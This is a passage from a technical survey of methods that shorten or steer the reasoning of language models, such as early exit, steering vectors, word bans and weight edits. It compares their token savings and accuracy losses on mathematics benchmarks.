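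DEER, by Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, stops the reasoning instead of changing its course. Whenever the model is about to write a word such as "Wait", software inserts a prompt for the final answer and computes the model's confidence in its trial answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a p_i(a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the trial answer and $p_i(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ at position $i$. If the answer is 439, written as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, the confidence is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, the reasoning would end there. When the confidence is too low, the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

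The method depends on confidence being a good sign of correctness. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires these models to end their own reasoning after the trial answer. On MATH-500, this end signal alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone.

The cheapest control is a request for brevity, such as Vitenko's two-sentence instruction to solve the problem concisely.

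### How an edited description becomes a vector

SEAL and Manifold Steering derive their vectors from sorted examples. Vitenko's method, VERS ("Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer"), uses words to specify the desired change.

VERS relies on a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced as a way to read hidden states. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of a hidden state, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Nobody knows the correct description, so training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original. Some descriptions contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

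Vitenko trained such a pair on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. The reconstructor recovered 63% of the variance in the hidden states on web and chat text but only 30% on mathematical reasoning, so the descriptions miss most of what distinguishes one reasoning state from another.

To build the vector, Vitenko took a single correct solution to an AIME problem, the one in which the model computes an area of 624 although the problem gives 288. The solution has 35 paragraph breaks after which the model starts to doubt. At each one, the verbalizer described the hidden state, and the last paragraph of its description predicted what would come next. Right after the model noticed the contradiction, for example, the prediction was a sentence like "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko kept the rest of the description but replaced the prediction with a fixed text, in which the next sentence is an ordinary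 step such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." (The doubt in this example was useful, but the method makes no such distinction.)

The reconstructor then turned both versions into hidden states. If $e_i$ is the original description, $e_i'$ the edited one and $R$ the reconstructor, the edit at break $i$ corresponds to the difference

$$\delta_i = R(e_i') - R(e_i)$$

Vitenko scaled each difference to length 1, added them up and scaled the sum to length 1:

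$$N = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i / \|\delta_i\|}{\left\|\sum_i \delta_i / \|\delta_i\|\right\|}$$

Scaling the differences first gives every edit the same influence. Suppose there were only two differences, (30, 40) and (0, 2). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.6, 1.8), so $N \approx (0.32, 0.95)$. Without scaling, the longer difference would have almost entirely determined the result.

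When the model solves new problems, software adds $N$, scaled to the length of the hidden state, at every paragraph break from the 256th token on. Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor runs at this stage. Vitenko chose a steering strength of 1 for Qwen3-1.7B, which makes the added vector as long as the hidden state.

In a small experiment, Vitenko applied single edits at a quarter of this strength and confirmed that they do roughly what their words describe. At paragraph breaks where the model was about to write "Wait", the next paragraph started with doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 94.1% with a random vector and 74.2% with the edit. An edit in the opposite direction, which predicted a re-check, raised doubt at ordinary breaks from 8.8% to 35.1%.

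The choice of solution mattered little, because vectors built from other solutions had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another. The wording of the replacement text mattered more, as five paraphrases gave vectors with an average similarity of only 0.75. Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer is necessary, and the reconstructor might produce a similar vector from two handwritten sentences.

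### The cost in accuracy

The table compares VERS with the request for brevity on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy change | Brevity prompt: tokens saved | Brevity prompt: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 45.8% | −0.82 (−1.42 to −0.21) | 34.9% | −0.09 (−0.83 to +0.63) |
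| MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) | 23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) |

On GSM8K, VERS and the prompt both stay within Vitenko's 2-point margin. VERS saves more tokens, but its accuracy loss is statistically clear, while the prompt shows no clear loss. On MATH-500, both clearly lose accuracy and neither stays within the margin.

The prompt did especially well on 322 GSM8K questions of which the model normally solves only 63%, raising accuracy by 2.6 points and saving 32% of the tokens. On the same questions, VERS saved 51% of the tokens but left accuracy about the same, 2.8 points below the prompt's. On MATH-500, VERS removed 89% of the doubtful paragraphs and the prompt only 29%, so much of the prompt's saving must come from elsewhere, probably from shorter steps.

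Vitenko then ran VERS and three published methods on the same 400 MATH questions, none of which are in MATH-500. The model answered each question four times. The token counts for DEER include the discarded trial answers.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 | −4.62 to −1.69 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 | −3.00 to −0.31 |
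| Word ban at paragraph starts | 24.8% | −2.62 | −4.00 to −1.31 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 | −7.00 to −3.25 |
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4% | −1.06 | −2.38 to +0.25 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 | −3.38 to −0.25 |
| SEAL's vector, steered like half-strength VERS | 19.5% | −2.25 | −3.69 to −0.94 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 | −4.75 to −1.31 |

No method stays within the 2-point margin, because every interval reaches below −2. Only the interval for SEAL at its default strength includes zero, and that version also saves the fewest tokens.

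Some methods still shorten reasoning with less loss of accuracy than others. Half-strength VERS cut token use by 11 percentage points more than tuned SEAL, at almost the same accuracy. DEER cut it by 5 points more than full-strength VERS, also at about the same accuracy. Banning the words everywhere was the worst choice, since it saved barely more tokens than half-strength VERS (30.5% against 29.8%) and lost three times as much accuracy. Banning them only at paragraph starts did less harm, perhaps because words like "but" and "however" also have ordinary uses in the middle of an argument.

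The comparison includes neither Manifold Steering nor the brevity prompt. Vitenko also rebuilt SEAL's vector and applied it one layer later than the original code does.

### Harder problems lose more

On MATH-500, the accuracy change for VERS grew steadily worse with difficulty:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change (points) | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −8.2 |

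The level 5 questions also had the smallest saving, at 24.8% of tokens.

Vitenko next added larger Qwen3 models and tested on 128 competition problems from AIME, HMMT and the somewhat easier AMC 2023. To reuse the vector $N$ in each larger model, Vitenko ran the same texts through that model and the 1.7B model, fitted a linear map from the 1.7B model's hidden states to the larger model's, and applied the map to $N$. Each larger model needed its own steering strength.

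| Qwen3 model | Accuracy without steering | Change with VERS (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

The 8B model clearly lost less accuracy than the 1.7B model, but for the two largest models the difference from the 1.7B model could be due to chance. Size alone therefore does not eliminate the loss. On 400 ordinary MATH questions, the three larger models had lost less than a point each, but they solve about 98–99% of those questions without steering.

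VERS lost much more accuracy per token saved on harder problems. For every 10% of tokens it saved in the 1.7B model, accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, 1 point on MATH-500 and 5 points on the competition problems. Halving the strength did not clearly reduce the loss on the competition problems, which was still 5.6 points. Among other methods, SEAL saved 3.7% of the 1.7B model's tokens and lost 4.3 points, while DEER saved 7.6% and lost 2.2 points, though the interval for DEER's loss included zero.

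The obvious explanation for the lost accuracy is that harder problems need more of their checks, and a fixed vector does not adjust when the model is checking too little. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that steering away from overthinking without a defined target can overshoot and cause underthinking. Random vectors of the same size did not lower accuracy on MATH-500, so the loss there comes from the vector's direction, not just its size. But the direction may do more than suppress checks. On the competition problems, the steered 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and nobody has separated the effect of such disruptions from the effect of missing checks.

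### Two attempts to spare the useful checks

If shortened reasoning loses correct answers because it skips checks, a developer would want to steer only before the useless checks. The model's hidden states contain some information about which checks are useful. Vitenko trained a probe on them to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a check that would correct a wrong answer was about to start. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84.

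Vitenko first rebuilt the vector using only breaks before useless checks, hoping it would leave useful checks alone. But the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with vectors built from useful checks or from all checks. On 400 questions from levels 4 and 5, it saved 30.2% of tokens and lost 3.7 points, while the original saved 29.5% and lost 3.3 points. The start of a useful check evidently looks much like the start of a useless one in the model's hidden states, at least on average.

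The other attempt kept the original vector and used the probe as a gate. Whenever the probe predicted a useful check, the software skipped the push at that break and the next three. As a control, Vitenko skipped the same share of breaks at random. On another 400 hard questions, the gate scored 1.0 point lower than random skipping (interval −2.7 to +0.6) and saved 20.1% of tokens, while random skipping saved 29.5%.

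An AUROC of 0.84 is too low for a gate here because useful checks are so rare. Of every 1,000 paragraph breaks, only about 5 come before a useful check. The gate's threshold selected the 100 breaks with the highest scores, which included about 2 of those 5 and 98 false alarms. In the steered solutions, the gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping (0.48 per solution against 0.24), but also 2.6 times as many useless ones (7.6 against 2.9).

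These are only two designs, and the labels they rely on are crude. More than half of all episodes start and end with a wrong answer. The probe's training data counted none of these as useful, though some may be necessary steps towards a later correction.

### Stopping once the answer has settled

A developer could also let the model check freely until its answer stops changing. Vitenko tested this on 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K, chosen to include many that Qwen3-1.7B usually gets wrong. At each paragraph break, the software asked for the current answer, and it treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed. That took about 540 tokens in the median case. The model then continued from exactly the same text in five ways:

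| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 | −13.7 (−17.8 to −9.6) |
| Stop reasoning and write a final response | 49.4% | 0 | −3.9 (−7.3 to −0.5) |
| Continue as normal | 53.2% | 2,388 | – |
| Continue with VERS | 53.0% | 588 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.7) |
| Continue with a difference-of-means vector | 54.5% | 1,468 | +1.3 (−1.3 to +3.8) |

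The answer a model settles on is therefore often not its best one. Having the model write out a final response recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because it could still work through the solution there. Steering the later reasoning kept more accuracy than cutting it short, although the interval for VERS is too wide to rule out a 3-point loss.

This experiment tested agreement between answers, not DEER's confidence score, and its questions were harder than GSM8K as a whole. Still, anyone who stops a model early should compare the results with full reasoning, and a fixed token limit is another useful comparison. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared learned stopping rules with fixed token limits across four models and five benchmarks. Both had to meet the same bound on errors caused by stopping early, and neither was better in every case.

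### Why other papers report no loss

The papers that introduced the other methods mostly report shorter reasoning at equal or higher accuracy. Their experiments differ from Vitenko's in several ways.

| Paper | Models | Questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SEAL) | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B, QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, GSM8K, coding | 12–50% | up to +11.0 |
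| Huang and colleagues (Manifold Steering) | R1-Distill, 1.5B to 14B | GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 | 11–71% | −3.3 to +16.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (NoWait) | QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 13–31% | −2.2 to +6.0 |
| Yang and colleagues (DEER) | R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B to 32B | MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, GPQA | 31–43% on average | +1.7 to +5.7 on average |

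SEAL's 11-point gain, from 67.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, depends on greedy decoding. With random sampling, the same model solved 79.9% without steering and 81.6% with SEAL, so most of the original gain made up for a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues note that SEAL keeps models from getting trapped in endless checking, which would help most when decoding is greedy. Under sampling, the gains on MATH-500 were small, between 1.4 and 1.7 points, in all three models they sampled from. On coding problems, the gains under sampling were 2.6 to 6.6 points. Vitenko tested no coding tasks, so the two sets of results don't conflict on coding.

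A limit on output length can also hide a loss of accuracy, because an answer cut off by the limit usually counts as wrong. Suppose the limit cuts off 10 of a model's 100 answers, and a method that shortens reasoning lets 6 of them finish, 3 correctly. The method could then turn 3 other answers from right to wrong without lowering the score. Users with the same limit do benefit from the answers that now finish correctly, but the unchanged score does not show that the shorter reasoning is as sound.

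Huang and colleagues used a limit of 16,384 tokens, half what Vitenko allowed on MATH and competition problems. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 11,278 tokens without steering, so it probably hit the limit often. Manifold Steering raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%, but SEAL and another early-stopping method each raised it to 46.7%. Three quite different methods gained this much over the same baseline, so the baseline is probably too low.

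Baselines also differ widely between papers. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 50.0% of the problems in Huang and colleagues' experiment, using an average of 10,784 tokens. In the first version of the DEER paper, the same model solved 26.7% with 3,787 tokens. DEER raised this to 33.3%, still well below Huang and colleagues' baseline. The published version of the DEER paper (Yang et al., 2026) extends the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports average gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points.

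The competition sets are also small. Manifold Steering's 16.7-point gain on AIME 2024 is only 5 problems out of 30, and every AIME score in that paper is a whole number of problems, as a single run would produce. Even on MATH-500, an observed change of zero would not meet Vitenko's margin if 8% of the answers changed between the two runs.

NoWait, which bans doubt words, provides the strongest evidence that reasoning can be shortened without losing correct answers. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 32,768 tokens and averaged five runs. Accuracy rose in five of their nine combinations of model and contest and fell in four, never by more than 2.2 points. When Vitenko banned doubt words everywhere, Qwen3-1.7B lost 5 points on easier questions. Model size probably explains the difference, since Wang and colleagues tested much larger models on these contests. But they used only 30 or 40 problems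 per contest, and the ban lowered accuracy on other tasks. On EMMA-mini, a set of visual reasoning problems, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% fewer tokens and lost 7.3 points.

Vitenko's results cover only mathematics and one family of models, and none of the other papers reports intervals for its accuracy changes. A fair test of whether larger models can stay accurate without "Wait" would run NoWait on a few hundred competition problems, with several attempts at each and a length limit that the unsteered model rarely reaches.

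## Can steering make a model's answers more accurate?

Steering can raise accuracy, in some experiments by more than 40 percentage points. Most of the large gains come from problems the model could already solve, but where it did not finish its answer or did not write it in the format the scoring program expected. There is little evidence so far that a steering vector lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

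### Adding an ability or bringing one out

Accuracy measures how often a model succeeds, so steering can raise it without enabling the model to solve any new problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and steering raises this to 60%. The unsteered model would have a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts ($1 - 0.9^{32}$), so steering has brought out an ability the model already had. To show that steering added an ability, an experimenter would need problems that the steered model solves and the unsteered model fails however often it tries.

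Models also fail for reasons that have little to do with how well they reason. A model may repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, hit that limit partway through a sound solution, or give the right answer in a format that the scoring program can't parse. A steering vector that fixes any of these faults raises accuracy even if the model reasons no better.

### One trained vector per layer

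In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors. They added one vector at the end of every layer and froze the model's weights. They rewarded the model only when it put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusted 131,072 numbers, equal to about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

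The table compares these vectors with reinforcement learning on all the weights. Scores are averages over eight attempts at each of 500 questions. The training problems came from the same dataset as the questions.

| Model | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: all weights | MATH-500: before | MATH-500: vectors | MATH-500: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
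| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The steering vectors matched or nearly matched full training on the instruct model, beat it once, and fell 5 to 7 points short in the other five cases. In those five, they still achieved about 80% or more of the gain from full training.

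Sinii and colleagues conclude that the ability was already in the models. Their argument assumes that a vector can only amplify features a network already has, which the experiment doesn't test. The conclusion is still plausible, because the vectors are the same for every problem and the original weights must therefore do all the computation that differs between problems. The vectors also carried over to other questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors trained only on GSM8K reached 22.8% on MATH-500, as high as those trained on MATH.

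The vectors probably raised scores partly by bringing out the model's habit of boxing its answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K before training, while its instruct version scored 66.0%, and a difference in arithmetic ability alone can't easily explain a gap that wide. An experimenter could check this by accepting correct answers in any form, by showing the untrained model a few solved examples with boxed answers, or by training vectors with a reward for the box alone. The instruct model's gains of 21 points on GSM8K and 18 on MATH-500 are a better guide to any improvement in reasoning, though it may also have left some answers unboxed.

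### Removing accidental re-checks from the examples

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve a steering vector by choosing better examples to build it from. They started from SEAL, which uses keywords to find the points where a model re-checks its work or changes its approach. But models generate words partly at random, so at many of these points the model might just as easily have carried on calculating. In those cases, the hidden state contains little that is specific to re-checking.

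To find out how often this happens, Zhuang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 100 MATH training problems and used keywords to identify 541 paragraphs where the model seemed to re-check its work or change its approach. They cut the text off at the start of each paragraph and had the model write ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens. On average, only 17% of the continuations contained a re-check or change of approach, and at 54% of the points none did. The researchers kept the 36 points where the behaviour recurred in at least eight of the ten continuations and discarded the other 93.3% as unstable.

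That percentage depends on a strict threshold. A re-check that the model makes half the time counts as unstable, even though it happens too often to be an accident. If a behaviour's true probability is 10%, there is a 35% chance that it appears in none of ten continuations.

A simple model explains why filtering could help. Suppose the hidden state at point $b$ is

$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu_b + \epsilon_b$$

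Here $\delta$ is the direction for re-checking, $\mu_b$ depends on the content of the problem, and $\epsilon_b$ is noise. The switch $z_b$ is 1 if the model is committed to re-checking and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all 541 points keeps only 17% of the length of $\delta$, while averaging over the 36 stable ones keeps about 90%, so the signal becomes 5.4 times as strong. Averaging fewer states also leaves more noise, by a factor of about $\sqrt{541/36} \approx 3.9$ if the noise is independent. In that case, the signal-to-noise ratio improves only about 1.4-fold. A stricter threshold of 0.9 left too few points and gave lower accuracy.

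The final method also removes four directions that describe the content of the questions, which adds less than a point. The results on MATH-500, with greedy decoding, were:

| Token limit | No steering | SEAL | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

At the higher limit, the filtered vector is 5 points ahead of SEAL, the strongest alternative. The improvement seems to come from the filter itself, because at the lower limit, vectors built from the same small number of randomly chosen points averaged 42.5%, no better than SEAL. The lead may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 by its accuracy on MATH-500, the same questions they used for the main test.

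Most of the 17.6-point gain over no steering may come from solutions that now fit within the token limit or escape the loops that greedy decoding encourages. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens lifted the unsteered model's accuracy by 42.6 points, so the lower limit had clearly cut off many good solutions, and the higher one may still cut off some. Steering shortened the average response from 1,547 to 1,008 words. In Chen and colleagues' tests of SEAL with random sampling, the same model solved 79.9% of MATH-500 without steering, slightly more than the filtered vector achieves here. A run with random sampling and a limit that the unsteered model rarely reaches would show whether these effects explain most of the gain.

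### A weight edit that amounts to steering

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra could read and change the weights and run the model in up to 50 batches, but could not train it. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, while the share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

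Takehi and colleagues present the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimise the weights of other networks directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is activation steering in another form. Astra wrote pairs of short reasoning passages, one with repetition and one without, ran them through the model and computed a direction that separates the two kinds. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes four of these pairs and shows that the direction is an ordinary difference of means.

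The rest is algebra. The small neural network in each layer ends with a matrix $W$, which multiplies each neuron's activation $a_j$ by a column $w_j$ and adds up the results. In layers 15 and 19, Astra replaced 64 columns with

$$w_j' = w_j - 6\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction for looping. If $J$ is the set of edited columns, the layer's new output is

$$W'a = Wa - 6\Big(\sum_{j \in J} a_j\,(u \cdot w_j)\Big)u$$

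The second term is a push along a fixed direction. The sum in brackets is the amount the edited neurons would normally write along $u$, so the strength of the push depends linearly on their current activations.

For example, let $u = (1, 0)$ and $w_j = (2, 1)$. The edited column is $(2 - 12,\, 1) = (-10, 1)$. At an activation of 0.5, this neuron used to add (1, 0.5) to the hidden state and now adds (−5, 0.5), so it pushes away from looping five times as strongly as it used to push towards it. At an activation of zero, the neuron adds nothing before or after the edit.

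The push should therefore be strongest when the model is looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that the edited neurons normally write 40–56% more along $u$ in looping text than in text that the model finishes.

The direction of the edit matters. Barry reports that in Astra's own trials on training problems, the unedited model solved about 9%, an edit along a random direction solved 12.5%, and the final edit solved 55%. Astra's choice of columns matters less. Barry replaced its eight-hour search with an optimisation that takes about a minute and changes only eight columns per layer. This version scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. It scored 47.8% when the direction was computed from the model's own text, without another language model. Wang and colleagues also find that Astra's short synthetic texts give a better direction than the model's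 real output, and that training the part that sets the strength improves the edit further.

### What the edit leaves unchanged

Takehi and colleagues noted that ending loops lets a model finish answers it could already work out. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tested whether this explains the whole gain. Raising the unedited model's token limit from 32,768 to 81,920 lifted its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 9.4% to 9.6%, because the model was stuck in loops. They then switched off its thinking mode, so that it answered without a long chain of thought. The unedited model now scored 48.6%, compared with 51.7% for the edited one in their reproduction. This change of settings recovered 93% of the gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K.

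The researchers also gave the unedited model 32 more attempts at each of the 426 MATH-500 problems on which it had looped in all four normal attempts. It made four attempts under each of eight changes to how it generates text, such as a higher temperature (more randomness in choosing tokens), a penalty for repetition, or turning off thinking mode. Of the edited model's correct answers to these problems, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model solved at least once in those 32 attempts.

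That left 101 problems the unedited model had not solved. Given 32 attempts at each, the edited model solved 36. The unedited model solved 55 when given another 32 attempts with thinking off, so the edited model's result is not evidence of a new ability. With the number of finished attempts equalised, the edited model solved 21 fewer problems than the unedited model, with an interval from 9 to 33. The result on GSM8K was similar.

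A test like this is only informative if it can detect an added ability. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained the same small model on solutions from a 9-billion-weight model. On GSM8K, the trained versions solved more of the leftover problems than the unedited model with thinking off. On MATH-500 they did not, so the test could miss an added ability there. However, the edited model was clearly behind, not just level.

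One attempt by the edited model was correct more often than one attempt under the best of the eight changes, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K, with unfinished answers counted as wrong. But the edited model used 2.6 times as many tokens as the unedited model with thinking off on MATH-500, and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. When the researchers let the unedited model use at most as many tokens as the edited model on several short attempts and took the most common answer, it scored 56.1% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for the edited model, and the two tied on GSM8K.

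The edit compared best with the alternatives on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Switching thinking off produced only 56% of the edit's gain there, and voting did not match the edit. The beyond-reach count was inconclusive on these questions, so the edit could still have added a small amount of ability. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the edit gained just 3.5 points, and a higher temperature gained 2.0. The unedited model is right on only 48.7% of the MedQA answers it finishes, so finishing more of them can't help much.

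Syed ran another control that had been missing, ordinary training of an equally small part of the network. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 well-chosen weights on the model's own correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to about 43%. Training the same number of weights in random positions raised it to only 16.3%, but training 139,750 random weights raised it to 43.4%. An edit of Astra's size is therefore not unusually small for this purpose. Syed also trained just four columns in the first three layers, then replaced them with three fixed vectors, which add constants to the unedited model as bias-only adaptation does. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors and 42.7% with the trained columns.

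Which edit scores higher depends on the token limit. Under Astra's settings but with only 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a larger one of Syed's, applied at half strength, scored 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's alone. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the second edit makes the model stop once it is done. The score is too high to dismiss, but Yang and colleagues did not test the combination, and a higher score on single attempts can't show that the model solves problems it never solved before.

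### Steering towards correctness itself

All these gains came from changing a habit or from training on the final result. Another approach is to look for a direction that represents being on the right track and push the model along it. Nwadike and colleagues tried this in ChainSearch, a task built around a number puzzle. They trained a model with 3 million weights from scratch, first on less orderly searches and then on about a million worked puzzles.

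In one puzzle, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The example solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450, undoes that with the command "BACK", and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The rules are simple enough that the researchers could check after every step whether the model could still reach the target without going back, so they could label each step and not just the final answer.

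The probes' AUROC for predicting the final answer was above chance early on and reached about 0.94 by the end, but steering brought little or no gain in accuracy. In tests on 256 puzzles, one difference-of-means vector corrected 5 wrong answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, while a probe direction corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. A vector trained to make correct final answers more likely corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

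The best of these results is a net gain of 0.8 points, with a rough interval from −1.4 to +2.9, so a small benefit is still possible. Larger models may also have more unused ability that steering could bring out than a model trained on a single puzzle. But the experiment shows that a state can indicate whether a solution is going well without providing a way to improve it. Steering has to change which numbers the model picks to replace 6 × 75 with 10 × 50, and the numbers that help differ from puzzle to puzzle.

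## Can instructions, demonstrations or guided word choice work better?

An instruction in the prompt controls the form of an answer much more reliably than a steering vector, but reasoning models mostly don't follow instructions about how to reason. Using a second model to guide word choice can raise reasoning scores. Choosing among whole candidate sentences can change a model's decisions with little visible damage to the text, but the effect of this on reasoning accuracy is unknown.

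### How a prompt changes the next token

The model can attend to the instruction as it writes each token, which changes its hidden states and therefore the next-token probabilities. Heyman and Vandeputte found that this change is strong at some tokens and slight at others. For example, an instruction to end with a question can have little effect until the last sentence, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes the hidden states in the same direction at every token.

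Cai and colleagues compared prompting with steering on five rules that a program can check: write in lowercase, write one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, or end with "Hope this helps!" They built steering vectors from questions with and without the instruction, then applied the vectors to new questions without it. In three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, prompts achieved 90–96% compliance on average, compared with 28–39% for each model's best steering method. No steering method ever produced the "Hope this helps!" ending, which requires specific words at a specific point. Adding a constant vector is badly suited to producing them.

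The prompt's advantage did not extend to reasoning. On 280 MATH-500 problems, an instruction describing the target behaviour cost Qwen3-8B 6 correct answers and Gemma-2-9B 7, and gained Llama-3.1-8B 10. The best steering method for each model gained between 2 and 9, and picking the best of five or six methods after the test flatters steering. (A request for shorter reasoning cut its length by 30–42% and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points.)

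### Demonstrations and the vectors made from them

Developers can also show the model what they want by putting examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model gives "late" a high probability without being told to produce opposites. Picking up a pattern from the prompt in this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

Much of what the demonstrations contribute fits into a single vector. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes three ways to get one. A function vector combines the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) whose outputs carry the task. A task vector is a hidden state produced by the demonstrations, which researchers combine with a new query. An in-context vector is a direction computed from demonstrations that shifts the hidden states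 for a new query. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes function vectors as compressing the whole task into one vector that triggers the same function in other contexts. With such a vector, the model could answer "early →" with "late" without seeing any examples.

The simplest method is again the difference of means. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) averages the hidden states at the final token over 15 inputs with correct demonstrations, subtracts the average over 15 inputs without demonstrations, and adds the result to the final token's hidden state in a new prompt. It reports the best accuracy over all layers and eight or more strengths, so its scores reflect the best setting, which a developer would still have to find.

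A fixed vector can indicate which task to perform, but it is the same for every query. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, each new token can draw on different parts of them. The vectors may also work poorly in a model's own reasoning. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained a coding model to track which of eight states a system is in. Vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the model's own step-by-step traces, so the researchers rebuilt the vectors from 1,024 examples of those traces, using the five most effective attention heads.

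Demonstrations are also a weak way to teach long reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) put one long worked solution in the prompt of a model that normally reasons briefly. The model wrote more, but its accuracy sometimes fell and was generally lower than with their own method.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

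A developer who wants fewer re-checks needs the model to follow instructions while it reasons, and reasoning models are bad at this. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with a rule such as to use a certain language, stay under a word limit or avoid commas. The models obeyed the rule 57.3% of the time when it applied to reasoning written out in the main response, but 15.6% of the time when it applied to the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model produced a chain of thought in JSON (a data format that programs can read) or in capital letters.

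Compliance was lower on harder questions. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78 over the six models, though this estimate is rough because each model has only five data points.

Models can fail to follow even a trivial instruction about their thinking. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) asked models to start their thinking with "I am a large language model." Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so slightly more than half the time, and the other models did so less often. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put the sentence in the answer instead.

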